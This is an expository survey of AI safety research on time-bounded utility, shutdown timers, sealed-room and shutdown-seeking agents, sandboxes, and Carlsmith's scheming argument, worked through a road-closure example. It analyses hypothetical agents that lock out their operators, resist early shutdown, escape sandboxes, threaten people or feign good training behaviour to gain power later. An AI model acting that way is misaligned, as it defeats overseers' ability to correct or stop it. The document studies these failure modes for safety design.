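*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) studies the similar puzzle of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to influence the button, even when doing so requires sacrifices. The same incentive arises in the road example. If the agent expects a utility of a when the road becomes safe and b when it stays unsafe, it will give up as much as the difference between them to get the better outcome. It stays neutral only if a and b are exactly equal, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

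Software that designs controllers automatically has the same fault, as *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes. An engineer supplies an assumption A about the surroundings and a guarantee G, and the software looks for a controller that makes "if A then G" true. This condition is a disjunction, because it holds whenever A is false or G is true. In the paper's example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The controlled robot must keep visiting two of the corners, assuming the other robot keeps visiting the other two. A tool called slugs produced a controller that moves its robot into one of the other robot's corners and leaves it there forever. The other robot can no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption is false, and the controller meets its specification even though its robot doesn't keep visiting its own two corners.

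Majumdar and colleagues also require that the surroundings always have some way left to make A true. For the road, this would rule out any plan under which the surface can no longer become safe. No formula about a single course of events can express this requirement, because it concerns what could still happen from each state. Their algorithm nevertheless enforces it, and its running time grows no faster with the size of the problem than that of the usual method. The approach suits a maze in which the other robot will move as soon as it can. It gives less protection on a road, because the requirement is met for as long as somebody might come and make the surface safe.

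### When the world is "eventually restored"

Suppose the designers charge the agent for pouring concrete across the road, but waive the charge if the road is eventually restored. "Eventually" is again an "or" over all future times. Computer scientists have a standard way of describing what is wrong with it. A safety property rules out something bad, and a liveness property requires something good to happen at some point. ("Safety" here is a technical term and has nothing to do with whether cars can use the road.) Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference precise. Let σ be an endless sequence of states, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence, and β any endless continuation. Then:

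Safety: if σ violates P, there is some i such that σᵢβ violates P for every β.

Liveness: for every α, there is some β such that αβ satisfies P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, but no finite record can show that a liveness property has been violated. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives the example "eventually x = 3". Whatever values x has taken so far, the next one could be 3. Similarly, if concrete has covered a road for fifty years, a crew could still clear it in the fifty-first, so there is never a day when the penalty can be applied. These definitions treat properties as true or false, whereas penalties are quantities, but *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends the distinction to quantities.

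An ideal expected utility maximiser would still lose utility if the road were never restored, but it may not have to restore the road itself. If there is a 5% chance each year that the city removes the barrier, the road will be cleared within a century with probability 0.994, and eventually with probability 1. The expected penalty is therefore zero, and concrete regains its lead of 0.019 over cones.

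Damage that nobody could ever repair is a partial exception. Lamport describes a number that starts at 1, changes only when multiplied by a whole number from 2 to 7, and must be odd infinitely often. Multiplying it once by an even number makes it even forever. The requirement is still formally a liveness property, but anyone who knows the rules can then see that it has failed. Similarly, a checker could tell that an agent had violated "eventually restored" if the agent burned a painting, but not if it polluted a lake that would take a fortune to clean, even though that damage is permanent for practical purposes.

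If a condition says "by 18:00" instead of "eventually", the record up to 18:00 settles whether it was met. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a promise of something good within a certain time has many characteristics of safety, because time can be relied on to keep moving. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound", and an unbounded wait is often unacceptable. The paper introduces an operator that requires a bound without specifying one. That isn't enough for a single barrier, since a bound of a century would qualify.

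The difference also affects what an agent can learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an agent learning by trial and error can be guaranteed, with high probability, to find a nearly optimal policy only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it has met its objective. In their counterexample, one action has a small probability p of leading to the goal, the other has the same probability of leading to a dead end, and otherwise nothing happens. After N tries, the probability that the agent has seen either outcome is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With ten thousand tries and a p of one in a million, that is about 1%, so the agent is almost certainly still guessing which action is better. For any number of tries, a small enough p keeps this probability just as low.

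The theorem covers "always" as well as "eventually". The city's possible conditions differ in what a finite record can settle:

| Condition | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restored at some time | Yes, once it happens | No |
| Open at every moment from 18:00 on | No | Yes, at the first closure |
| Restored at some time and open ever after | No | No |
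| Restored by 18:00 | Yes, once it happens | Yes, at 18:00 |
| Open from 18:00 to midnight | Yes, at midnight | Yes, at the first closure |

A road that opens for a single minute can satisfy "restored at some time", just as it can satisfy "reopened by 15:30". Requiring the road to stay open permanently from some moment on prevents this. Yang and colleagues give the equivalent formula for a pendulum, which must eventually become upright and remain so forever. But this condition is the hardest in the table to enforce, because no record, however long, can show whether it has been met, and it again gives the agent a reason to keep guarding the road. A dated window such as "open from 18:00 to midnight" requires the road to stay open for six hours, and anyone can check at midnight whether it did.

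### Dates, conjunctions and costs

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, which helps identify the part of an order that needs a deadline. "Closed until released" divides into "the road never opens before a release" and "a release eventually comes". The city can check a log for early openings, but it can never show that the agent has violated the second part unless it sets a deadline for the release.

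A fixed time alone, such as "Reopen at 15:00 regardless", removes the gain from keeping the road unsafe after that time, but it may send traffic over wet tar. Replacing "or" with "and" helps, because the agent can't choose the easier condition if the road must be both safe and open from 15:05 to 18:00. But if the score is all or nothing, a burst water main at 14:30 could put safety out of reach and leave the agent no reason even to collect the cones. Giving safety and openness separate weights keeps each worth pursuing. Each added condition also gives the agent more to verify. Ten independent conditions that each hold with probability 0.9996 all hold with probability 0.996, so the agent has ten small uncertainties it could spend resources on reducing.

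If the road might need to stay closed longer, the city can let an official decide whether to extend the closure and exclude any closure after 15:00 from the agent's score. The agent then gains nothing from the road being unsafe, and it gains from the road being safe only if its score rewards safety separately.

Penalizing actions stops needless recounting, but it also weakens a duty to restore that has no deadline. If the agent incurs a penalty of 0.01 for breaking up the barrier, and the city will probably do it in some later decade anyway, the agent waits. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for any barrier still there at 18:00 makes the agent break it up by then.

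The agent might still pour the concrete, however. If removal is certain to work and reduces utility by 0.01, pouring concrete and then removing it has an expected utility of 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989. Using cones has an expected utility of 0.98 if collecting them loses no utility. The agent therefore prefers cones only if removing the concrete reduces utility by more than 0.019. Below that threshold, it blocks the road with concrete at 14:00 and breaks it up by 18:00, regardless of any damage the drilling does to the drains.

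## Agents whose utility ends at a fixed time

"Restored by 18:00" puts a deadline on one condition. A designer can also put a deadline on the whole utility function, so that nothing after a set date counts for the agent. An agent with this kind of fixed horizon has no reason to start plans whose benefits come only after that date, which removes many of the usual reasons for gathering money, machines and influence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agent a lifetime of m steps and says the agent "does not care what happens after that (presumably the agent is then retired)".

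### Three ways of weighting the future

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents that receive a reward at every step and compare plans by adding up the rewards they expect. "Reward" here means something the agent itself values, not a score that a training process gives it. At step k, a plan has the value

V_k = Σ d(t, k) · r_t, summed over all steps t from k onward,

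where r_t is the expected reward at step t, and d(t, k) is the weight which that reward carries when the agent looks ahead from step k.

| Rule | Weight d(t, k) | Does the weight reach zero? | Does the agent keep to its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | 1 if t ≤ T, otherwise 0 | Yes, after step T | Yes |
| Rolling horizon | 1 if t < k + N, otherwise 0 | Yes, but the cut-off keeps moving | Not always |
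| Exponential discounting | γ to the power of t − k, with γ between 0 and 1 | No | Yes |

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually uses exponential discounting. Lattimore and Hutter mention one justification, that the agent may die at each step with probability 1 − γ. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) adds that discounting makes training more stable by reducing the errors and random variation that distant rewards bring into learning. Engineers may therefore set γ for reasons unrelated to how far ahead they want the agent to care.

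Discounting reduces the weight of future rewards but never to zero. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures an agent's effective horizon by the number of steps that use up half of the total weight. For γ = 0.95 this is about 14 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows the remaining share to be any fraction, not just half. With the same γ, 1% of the weight remains after 90 steps and a millionth after 270. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, everything beyond the next hundred steps is worth at most 0.12 of a single step's full reward today. An agent that has finished its job and has nothing better to do will still act to gain that small amount. The limit also depends on rewards being bounded. If they can double every ten steps, each ten-step stretch counts for about 20% more than the one before, because 2 × 0.95¹⁰ is about 1.2, and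 the distant future eventually outweighs the present.

A rolling horizon gives some rewards a weight of exactly zero, but only until the horizon reaches them. Suppose the road agent looks three hours ahead, and the city deducts 0.1 from its score if a barrier is still standing at 16:00. At noon the agent counts only what happens up to 15:00. Concrete scores 0.999 and cones 0.98, so it orders concrete. Just after 13:00, its horizon includes 16:00, so it counts the deduction. Concrete now scores 0.899, and the agent would give up as much as 0.081 to cancel its own order. If it had foreseen this at noon, it could have made the order impossible to cancel, because doing so was then worth up to 0.019 to it.

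People reverse their preferences in similar ways. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Their main theorem is that an agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment exactly when its later weights are a rescaled copy of its original ones, so that d(t, k) = α_k · d(t, 1) for every t from k onward. A fixed horizon meets this condition with α_k = 1, since the weights of the remaining steps never change. Exponential discounting meets it because each passing step multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number. A rolling horizon does not, because a step's weight changes from zero to one when the horizon reaches it, and rescaling cannot produce that change.

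In the worst case, an agent with a rolling horizon never does anything useful. Lattimore and Hutter describe a one-time reward that grows the longer the agent waits to collect it: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always sees a better reward at the next step, so it waits forever and collects nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95 collects at the fourth step, and one with a fixed horizon of twenty steps collects at the twentieth. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reproduced the failure in simulation, using a discount rule that was neither a fixed horizon nor exponential. At every step, the agent stayed beside a small immediate reward and planned to leave for a better one at the next step. Rolling horizons are still common in game-playing programs,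 where Lattimore and Hutter think they rarely cause serious trouble because few games offer rewards that grow this way.

### When gathering resources pays

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by working. It could instead spend ten steps gathering resources, earn nothing during that time, and then earn 2 per step. If N steps count, working from the start yields N and gathering first yields 2(N − 10). The two are equal at N = 20, so gathering pays only if more than twenty steps count. More generally, an investment that takes c steps and multiplies later reward by g pays only if

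N > g · c / (g − 1).

When N is no larger than c, the investment is never worthwhile, however large g is. For example, an agent with a fixed horizon of ten steps would not spend all ten acquiring the whole world.

Exponential discounting gives no such guarantee. A discounting agent gathers if 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above 0.933. With γ = 0.9 it turns down the doubling but accepts a tripling, and for any γ above zero, a large enough prize is worth waiting ten steps for.

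An agent with a rolling horizon of fifteen steps also turns down the doubling, even if it will run for a thousand steps and could nearly double its total. But it may acquire the same resources in smaller instalments. Suppose a round of gathering takes two steps and raises the reward per step by 20%, and the agent can repeat it without limit. By the formula, one round increases the total if more than twelve steps count. Looking fifteen steps ahead, the agent does best to gather for two rounds and then work for eleven steps, which yields 1.44 × 11 = 15.84 instead of 15. After the first round, however, the horizon has moved two steps further off, so the best plan is again to gather for two rounds before working. The agent therefore keeps gathering for as long as the opportunities last and never starts working. After four rounds, or eight steps, it has more than doubled the reward it could get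 per step. With a fixed horizon of fifteen steps, it would gather for two rounds and then work until the end.

A short horizon removes an agent's motive for investments that produce benefits slowly, and a fixed end also makes the agent stop investing as the end approaches. Under either limit, the agent can still have a motive for investments that produce benefits quickly.

### A timer made of two utility functions

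After a fixed horizon has passed, the agent is indifferent to everything, including whether it keeps running. A designer can give it a reason to stop by joining two utility functions that each cover a limited time. Let a time-bounded utility function be a pair (τ, R), where τ is a number of steps and R assigns a reward to the agent's state s and action a at each step from 0 to τ − 1:

U = Σ R(t, s_t, a_t), summed from t = 0 to τ − 1.

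R may change from one step to the next. The agent still keeps to its plans, because the reward for 14:30 depends on the date and not on how far away 14:30 is. Two such functions combine into a third:

(τ₁, R₁) followed by (τ₂, R₂) is the pair (τ₁ + τ₂, R), where R is R₁ up to step τ₁ and R₂ after that, with the step count for R₂ restarting from zero.

The result is time-bounded again, so a designer can chain any number of them.

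For a shutdown timer, R₁ rewards the job and gives between L and H at each step. R₂ lasts for one step and gives 0 if the agent is off and −τ₁(H − L)C if it is still running, where C > 1. The agent's actions during the job can change its total R₁ reward by at most τ₁(H − L), so the penalty is at least C times anything it could gain by running late.

If some policy is certain to shut the agent down on time, then an optimal policy leaves it running with probability at most 1/C. Let f be the probability that an optimal policy leaves the agent running. That policy's expected utility is at most τ₁H − f·τ₁(H − L)C. The policy that is certain to shut down has expected utility of at least τ₁L, even if it does the job as badly as possible. If f were greater than 1/C, the optimal policy's expected utility would be below τ₁L, so it would not be optimal. For a sixty-minute road closure with a reward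 between 0 and 1 per minute and C = 1,000, the penalty is 60,000 and the probability that the agent fails to shut down is at most 1 in 1,000.

The agent can't gain by trying to cause or prevent the change from R₁ to R₂, since it comes after τ₁ steps whatever the agent does. This makes the timer easier to design than the shutdown button that Thornley studies, which a person decides whether to press. The agent also has no reason to slow its own clock, because it would then still be running when the penalty begins. But the timer doesn't help people who want to stop the agent early, and the agent has some reason to resist them. Suppose locking its operators out would take six of the agent's sixty minutes, and that they will otherwise stop it at the start with probability q. Locking them out leaves 54 minutes of reward, compared with an expected 60(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the agent locks them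 out whenever q is above 0.1.

The proof assumes that certain shutdown is possible, which Bostrom's argument about doubt puts in question. If the best available policy fails to shut the agent down with probability ε, the same steps limit the chance that the agent stays on to ε + 1/C. This limit is still low, but the large penalty makes the agent give up part of its task to reduce small doubts. With C = 1,000, it would give up as much as 5.4 minutes of closed road to cut the chance of a failed shutdown from 0.0001 to 0.00001, so it would open the road five minutes early to check its off-switch. It might also set up another system to switch it off, and that system could keep running after the agent is off. With C = 10, the agent would give up only 0.054 of a minute for the same improvement, but the proof then allows it to stay on a tenth of the time. The designer also needs a correct test for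 whether the agent is off.

Standard learning methods need only a small change to handle such a function. They estimate Q, the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. With a time limit, the estimate also depends on the step:

Q(t, s, a) = R(t, s, a) + the expected value of the best Q(t + 1, s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and Q is zero once the last step has passed. The usual version leaves out t and multiplies the second term by γ. Whether an agent trained this way really adopts the time limit as its own is a separate matter.

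Operators who want more than an hour's work can review the agent after each run and then start another. This works only if the agent does not count rewards from the next run, because otherwise it has a reason to influence the review.

### A short view in an agent that keeps running

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) puts the time limit into the model that an agent uses for planning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.) The agent learns how the real world behaves and then builds a "planning world", a simulated future in which it searches for the best policy. In the short-horizon version, this future ends after N steps. The agent uses the best policy it finds to choose one real action, then builds a new planning world that also lasts N steps. Its horizon therefore rolls forward with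 each step, and it may go on acting forever.

Holtman claims three benefits. The agent never invests in new capabilities whose benefits arrive only after more than N steps, so its overseers have less to foresee. A mistake in its reward function about the distant future has no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its inability to plan further ahead. The first claim is correct as he words it, but the agent that gathers two steps at a time also satisfies it. An overseer looking at any one of its plans would see two short rounds of gathering and then eleven steps of work on its task.

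Holtman handles the end of the agent's activity separately, with interlocks that stop it when somebody presses a button or after a maximum number of steps. The planning world leaves out both interlocks, so the agent plans as if it will always carry on and has no direct reason to prevent either from triggering. Unlike the agent with a timer, it doesn't expect to be off at 15:00, so it may stop with half the cones still on the road. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could switch to a prepared shutdown routine instead of doing nothing. For the road, this routine would have to include collecting the cones.

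An agent may still have indirect reasons to interfere with its stop button. In Holtman's example, an agent that makes paperclips considers threatening people into helping it. The threat is more likely to work if they can't reach the stop button, so the agent plans to block the button first. Holtman also lists other possible failures, including a flawed model of the world and a random exploratory action that damages an interlock. He concludes that no technique can prove the remaining risk to be zero, and that designers should use several independent safeguards.

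### The sealed room

A time limit on an agent's utility does not limit when the agent can affect the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design in which the limits on utility and influence coincide. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its only door is shut. The episode ends when the operator leaves.

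At step j of episode i, the agent values a policy by the reward it expects in the rest of that episode:

V = E[r(i, j) + r(i, j + 1) + … + r(i, m − 1)],

where m is the number of steps in an episode. The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward that counts. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even if the agent knew everything and saw exactly how to seize control of its reward. An ordinary reward maximiser with the same knowledge would have a reason to take over and secure maximum reward for the rest of its existence.

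In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all of BoMAI's actions. BoMAI asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In other episodes, it follows the policy that scores best according to its most probable model of the world. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would and asks for help less and less. The proofs require that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. Guaranteeing this might require it to consider every computable model, which would make it impossible to run.

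The safety result similarly requires the agent to believe that power outside the room is useless to it. A model that predicts events in the room perfectly could still be wrong about whether rewards depend on what happens outside. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, states that BoMAI becomes unambitious in the limit, as it gains experience, but offers only informal reasons to expect it to be safe before then.

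The room also makes BoMAI poorly suited to tasks in the outside world, such as closing a road. BoMAI could draw up a plan for the closure, which the operator would take out of the room, but the agent has no interest in what happens after that. If the operator gives high marks to a plan that damages the drains, the agent has no reason to point out the damage. The room keeps the agent from arranging the outside world to suit itself, but the safety of using its answers depends on how well the operator judges them.

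### Wanting to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Obstacles keep the agent from shutting itself down too easily, and it works for people because they offer to remove the obstacles in return. In one example, the developers fear that the agent might learn to hack, so they put its off-button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The agent can earn access by completing tasks. If it learns to break the lock, it instead opens the safe and presses the button, and the developers find out that it had acquired the skill.

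Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down discourages over-verification, because an agent can't do anything after it shuts down and so would have to do all its checking beforehand. An agent with this goal also has less to doubt than one that makes paperclips, since any thinking agent can be certain that it hasn't shut down.

An agent that wants to be shut down permanently would not mind being deleted, but one that wants to be off only for a while has a reason to protect itself during that time, especially if it has other goals for later. Suppose an agent wants to be off overnight and to make 1,000 paperclips the next day, and it sees a 5% chance that its operators will delete it in the night. Removing that risk would raise its expected output by 50 paperclips, so it may build defences before it shuts down.

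A goal of being off at every moment from tonight onward, however, is as unbounded as "open ever after", so the agent gains by preventing anyone from restarting it. It might delete its backups before shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson mention the extreme case of an agent that regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world so that none of them can run. If the goal is instead to be shut down once, with no condition on what follows, the agent gains nothing by protecting or prolonging its shutdown. Training might still fail to produce this goal. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down.

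Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. He places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are software enclosures that restrict what it can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it and reach a simple off-switch just outside. The switch might be a public website that shuts the agent down the first time anyone visits it. An agent that gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, could switch itself off at once.

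Conitzer also lists the assumptions needed to prove that the scheme works. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an agent between these two levels before they build anything stronger. That agent must escape and press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop. If all of this holds, nobody builds an agent with dangerous abilities. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and presents them mainly to show how much could go wrong. People may reinforce the inner sandbox after each shutdown until the agent is useful again. They may also come to depend on an agent that escapes years later, so Conitzer prefers puzzles that an agent solves either at once or never.

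Soares and three co-authors raised the best-known objection in 2015, before either proposal was made. They argued that an agent that wants to be off will manipulate people into switching it off, and might threaten them or behave as badly as possible to do so. Goldstein and Robinson answer that such a failure ends with the agent off and the developers better informed. To deter bad behaviour, they suggest a slow shutdown, in which operators cut the agent's computing power until it is barely running and can do nothing to hurry them. This makes bad behaviour a less effective route to shutdown than doing the work, but it doesn't undo any harm the agent did to get the operators' attention. If an agent breaks the drains so that the city will switch it off, it still reaches its goal, and the shutdown doesn't repair the drains.

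### Harm before the end and damage after it

An agent with a short horizon can still cause harm quickly. Carlsmith remarks that a capable system can do a great deal in a short time, and the formula for gathering resources makes this more precise. If an agent needs ten steps to double its reward per step, gathering resources increases its total reward only when the horizon is longer than twenty steps. For a more capable agent that needs only one step, the threshold falls to two. A horizon that was safe for last year's agent may therefore be too long for this year's, and repeatedly shortening it would eventually leave the agent no time to do its job.

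One reply is that the horizon only has to be shorter than the time an agent would need to benefit from causing harm, even if harm remains possible. Other limits, such as the sealed room, can lengthen that time. Holtman also proposes a safeguard against sudden jumps in ability. His agent stops if the expected utility calculated in its planning world exceeds a set maximum, which may happen before it takes the first step of a plan that would give it great power. The designers have to choose the maximum well, and Holtman admits that an agent may find a dangerous plan that stays below it.

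An agent with a short horizon can still serve somebody else's long-term plan. Suppose a contractor offers the road agent a better barrier today in return for permanent access to the city's traffic system. Granting access doesn't lower the agent's utility, which ends at 15:00, so the agent accepts for even a tiny improvement. The same can happen if its job is to imitate people, because people plan for the long term.

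An agent with a fixed horizon loses no utility from damage that occurs after the horizon, and it has the most to gain from causing such damage near the end. Suppose a machine needs one step of maintenance in every five and breaks down if it misses one. With fewer than five steps left, the agent skips the maintenance, works for one more step, and leaves behind a machine that is about to fail. A rolling horizon of ten steps would prevent this because the breakdown would always fall within it, but an agent with a rolling horizon never reaches the end of its task.

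Chaining utility functions, like the weighted score, only partly solves the road problem. The city can add a reward for an open road until 18:00 and attach the shutdown timer after that. But the agent has to stay on for three more hours, and each extra period gives it more time in which gathering resources could be useful.

### Whether useful work fits inside a short horizon

If most valuable work needs long plans, people will build long-horizon agents whatever the risk. Goldstein and Robinson call the usefulness that a safe design gives up a "safety tax", and they point out that a high tax tempts firms to do without the design. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that this tax is low for short-horizon agents. They distinguish work that others can judge on its own merits when it is delivered, such as software, a scientific paper or a bridge design,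 from strategies whose value becomes clear only after years. They expect most of AI's power to come from systems that do the first kind of work.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is chaotic. Beyond some point in the future, even a very able forecaster predicts no better than simple rules of thumb, so extra intelligence brings less and less advantage as plans get longer. They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that society doesn't choose its long-term planners for raw cognitive ability. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have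 a decisive advantage.

The Swedish figures are weak evidence about machines because they compare groups of people who differ by only a fraction of a standard deviation, and we can't infer from them what a much larger difference would do. Some of the argument is also out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 and DALL-E were the leading examples of generative AI, and they observed that the most exciting advances had not come from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has since become a routine part of training the strongest models.

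Long horizons can also be valuable without special foresight. The agent that could double its reward after ten steps needs no difficult predictions, only the willingness to go ten steps without reward. An agent that looks fifteen steps ahead never makes that investment, because five steps at double the reward yield less than fifteen at the usual rate. Saving, training staff and building factories are often investments of this kind. A planner can also pursue a distant aim amid chaos without forecasting the whole route, by correcting its course as events unfold.

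People can do the long-term planning themselves. A human manager can decide on a ten-year programme and give each week's work to an agent that cares only about that week. Barak and Edelman favour roughly this arrangement. They accept that someone could build a capable long-term AI, and claim only that it would have no great advantage over people with short-term assistants. The arrangement works only if people can judge each week's work when they receive it. A bridge design counts as short-term work because engineers can assess it on delivery, but the bridge may stand for a century. The agent that designed it loses nothing if the engineers miss a flaw that will bring the bridge down in its thirtieth year.

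## Whether training produces goals that stay within a time limit

A manager who assigns an agent one week's work at a time relies on the agent to care only about that week. Designers can stop counting reward at the end of the week, but the trained agent may still care about a longer period, or about something else that happened to earn reward during training.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The answer depends partly on how far ahead their goals reach. In Carlsmith's example, a model earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. Training could produce an agent that wants as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes, or one that wants as many as possible over all time. If nothing in training lets an agent give up coins now for more coins later, both agents collect the same coins and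 earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour either.

A trade-off between coins now and coins later makes the ten-minute agent and the all-time agent behave differently. Suppose an agent can collect five coins a minute, or spend two of its ten minutes building a mine that starts producing an hour later. The ten-minute agent, which values only coins collected in that time, ignores the mine and collects 50. The all-time agent, which also values later coins, builds the mine and collects 40, so training pushes it towards ignoring mines. Designers could include such choices in training on purpose, ideally before the model understands that it is in training, as Carlsmith suggests for adversarial training in general. Once it understands this, an all-time agent could deliberately ignore the mine, score 50, and keep its goal until it is no longer being scored. Carlsmith calls an agent a schemer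 if it performs well in training as a way of getting power later.

The road agent raises the same difficulty. If the city's score is final at 15:00, an agent that cares about closing the road for an hour and an agent that wants permanent control of it can earn identical scores for years. A weakened roadbed that collapses three years later doesn't change the score, so training can't discourage that damage, whichever goal the agent acquires.

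### Two meanings of "episode"

Engineers usually treat a natural unit of activity, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user, as an episode and give the reward at its end. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. Training directly penalises a model for ignoring an action's consequences only within a certain period after the action, which he calls the incentivized episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because events after 1 July can't affect how training adjusts the model. It can be much shorter, and it may not match the intuitive episode.

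He illustrates the mismatch with an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If the incentivized episode is one day, the agent should learn to take the point, since giving forgoes it and earns nothing else that day. If the agent learns to give instead, it has learned to sacrifice today's reward for tomorrow's.

Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test on simple agents in 2020. By Carlsmith's account, agents trained with ordinary policy gradients, which make an action more likely when high reward follows it within the episode, learned to take the point. Q-learning gave mixed results, even though it was set to ignore reward from later days. Of the five agents whose results were plotted, three learned to take the point and two gave it away almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith attributes this to Q-learning's use of a running average of the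 reward that accompanies each action. An agent that usually gives also usually starts the day with a gift from the day before, so its average for giving includes many 10-point days that the current day's gift did not cause.

Selecting among whole agents can also lengthen the episode. In another of his examples, engineers train 1,000 StarCraft players for 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. This favors a player that sacrifices early games to be stronger in the hundredth, even if the training within each game rewards nothing beyond that game. He expects this selection to have a weaker effect than the training within each game, depending on the details. Designers who stop the road agent's reward at 15:00 therefore still need to examine the algorithm, how they choose between trained versions, and what the agent does when a poor result today could improve a later closure.

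### Arguments about goals that reach further

The basic argument against expecting a beyond-episode goal is that training doesn't directly push a model towards one. No training process can penalise a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion. Training will, however, penalise a model that gives up reward now for the sake of those galaxies. A model with such a goal can avoid the penalty only if it understands that it is being trained and pursues reward anyway. Carlsmith observes that this argument applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes.

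But training can produce long-term goals without directly selecting for them. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence the very distant future. A long-term goal might also be simpler for a network to represent than one with a time limit, which could make training more likely to find it. Carlsmith gives this simplicity argument little independent weight, and he doesn't see "five minutes" as a clearly simpler idea than "a month". He gives more weight to the argument that, if performing well in training is a useful way to gain power, a very wide variety of long-term goals would lead a model to perform well, while the short-term goals that would do so are much more specific.

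In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár that extends the counting argument. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. The agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, then for every reward function that favours shutting down, swapping two of its values gives an equally likely one that favours carrying on. Adding more states that the agent can keep returning to makes shutting down even less likely.

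Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it never saw one in training, because it has learned what snakes and theft are. By the same reasoning, a model that has completed thousands of tasks and stopped after each has learned something about stopping. His reply is convincing where the training data contain a relevant contrast. The two coin collectors are a harder case, because no example in their training separates "ten minutes" from "all time", and a network cannot work out from general competence which of the two its designers meant. Much of this dispute therefore depends on how often training includes situations like the mine.

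Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better than human model would be a schemer if developers trained it with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks, and if it pursued goals coherently and understood its situation. A schemer needs a goal that outlasts the episode, so his probability for such a goal under the same conditions must be at least as high. The figure is a personal judgement, and he thinks shorter training tasks would reduce it.

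Developers have commercial reasons to lengthen training episodes. If episodes last a month, training directly rewards concern for the whole month, so an agent that wants reward would have a reason to join any attempt to seize its reward process if the attempt would pay off within the month. Carlsmith also thinks that such training makes goals that extend beyond the month somewhat more likely, because the model learns to think about and predict distant consequences. He has a hunch that a model trained to care about a year might as easily care about the indefinite future, but admits that he doesn't know how to justify it.

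For still longer tasks, waiting for results is impractical. A company that wants an agent to raise next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long episodes, but it can reward short-term behaviour that a judge thinks is likely to raise profit. The agent may come to want either the profit or good marks from the judge. If it wants the profit, the company has intentionally created a goal that extends beyond the episode, but may not know exactly what that goal is. A judge who sees only the first week can't easily distinguish an agent that wants honest profit in three years from one that will harm other people to get it.

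### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Developers can train for a narrower property that they can observe, rather than hope that a time limit carries over from the reward to the goal. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured by the time until shutdown. Such an agent may prefer one hour-long run to another, but it has no preference between an hour-long run and a two-hour run, however good or bad either is.

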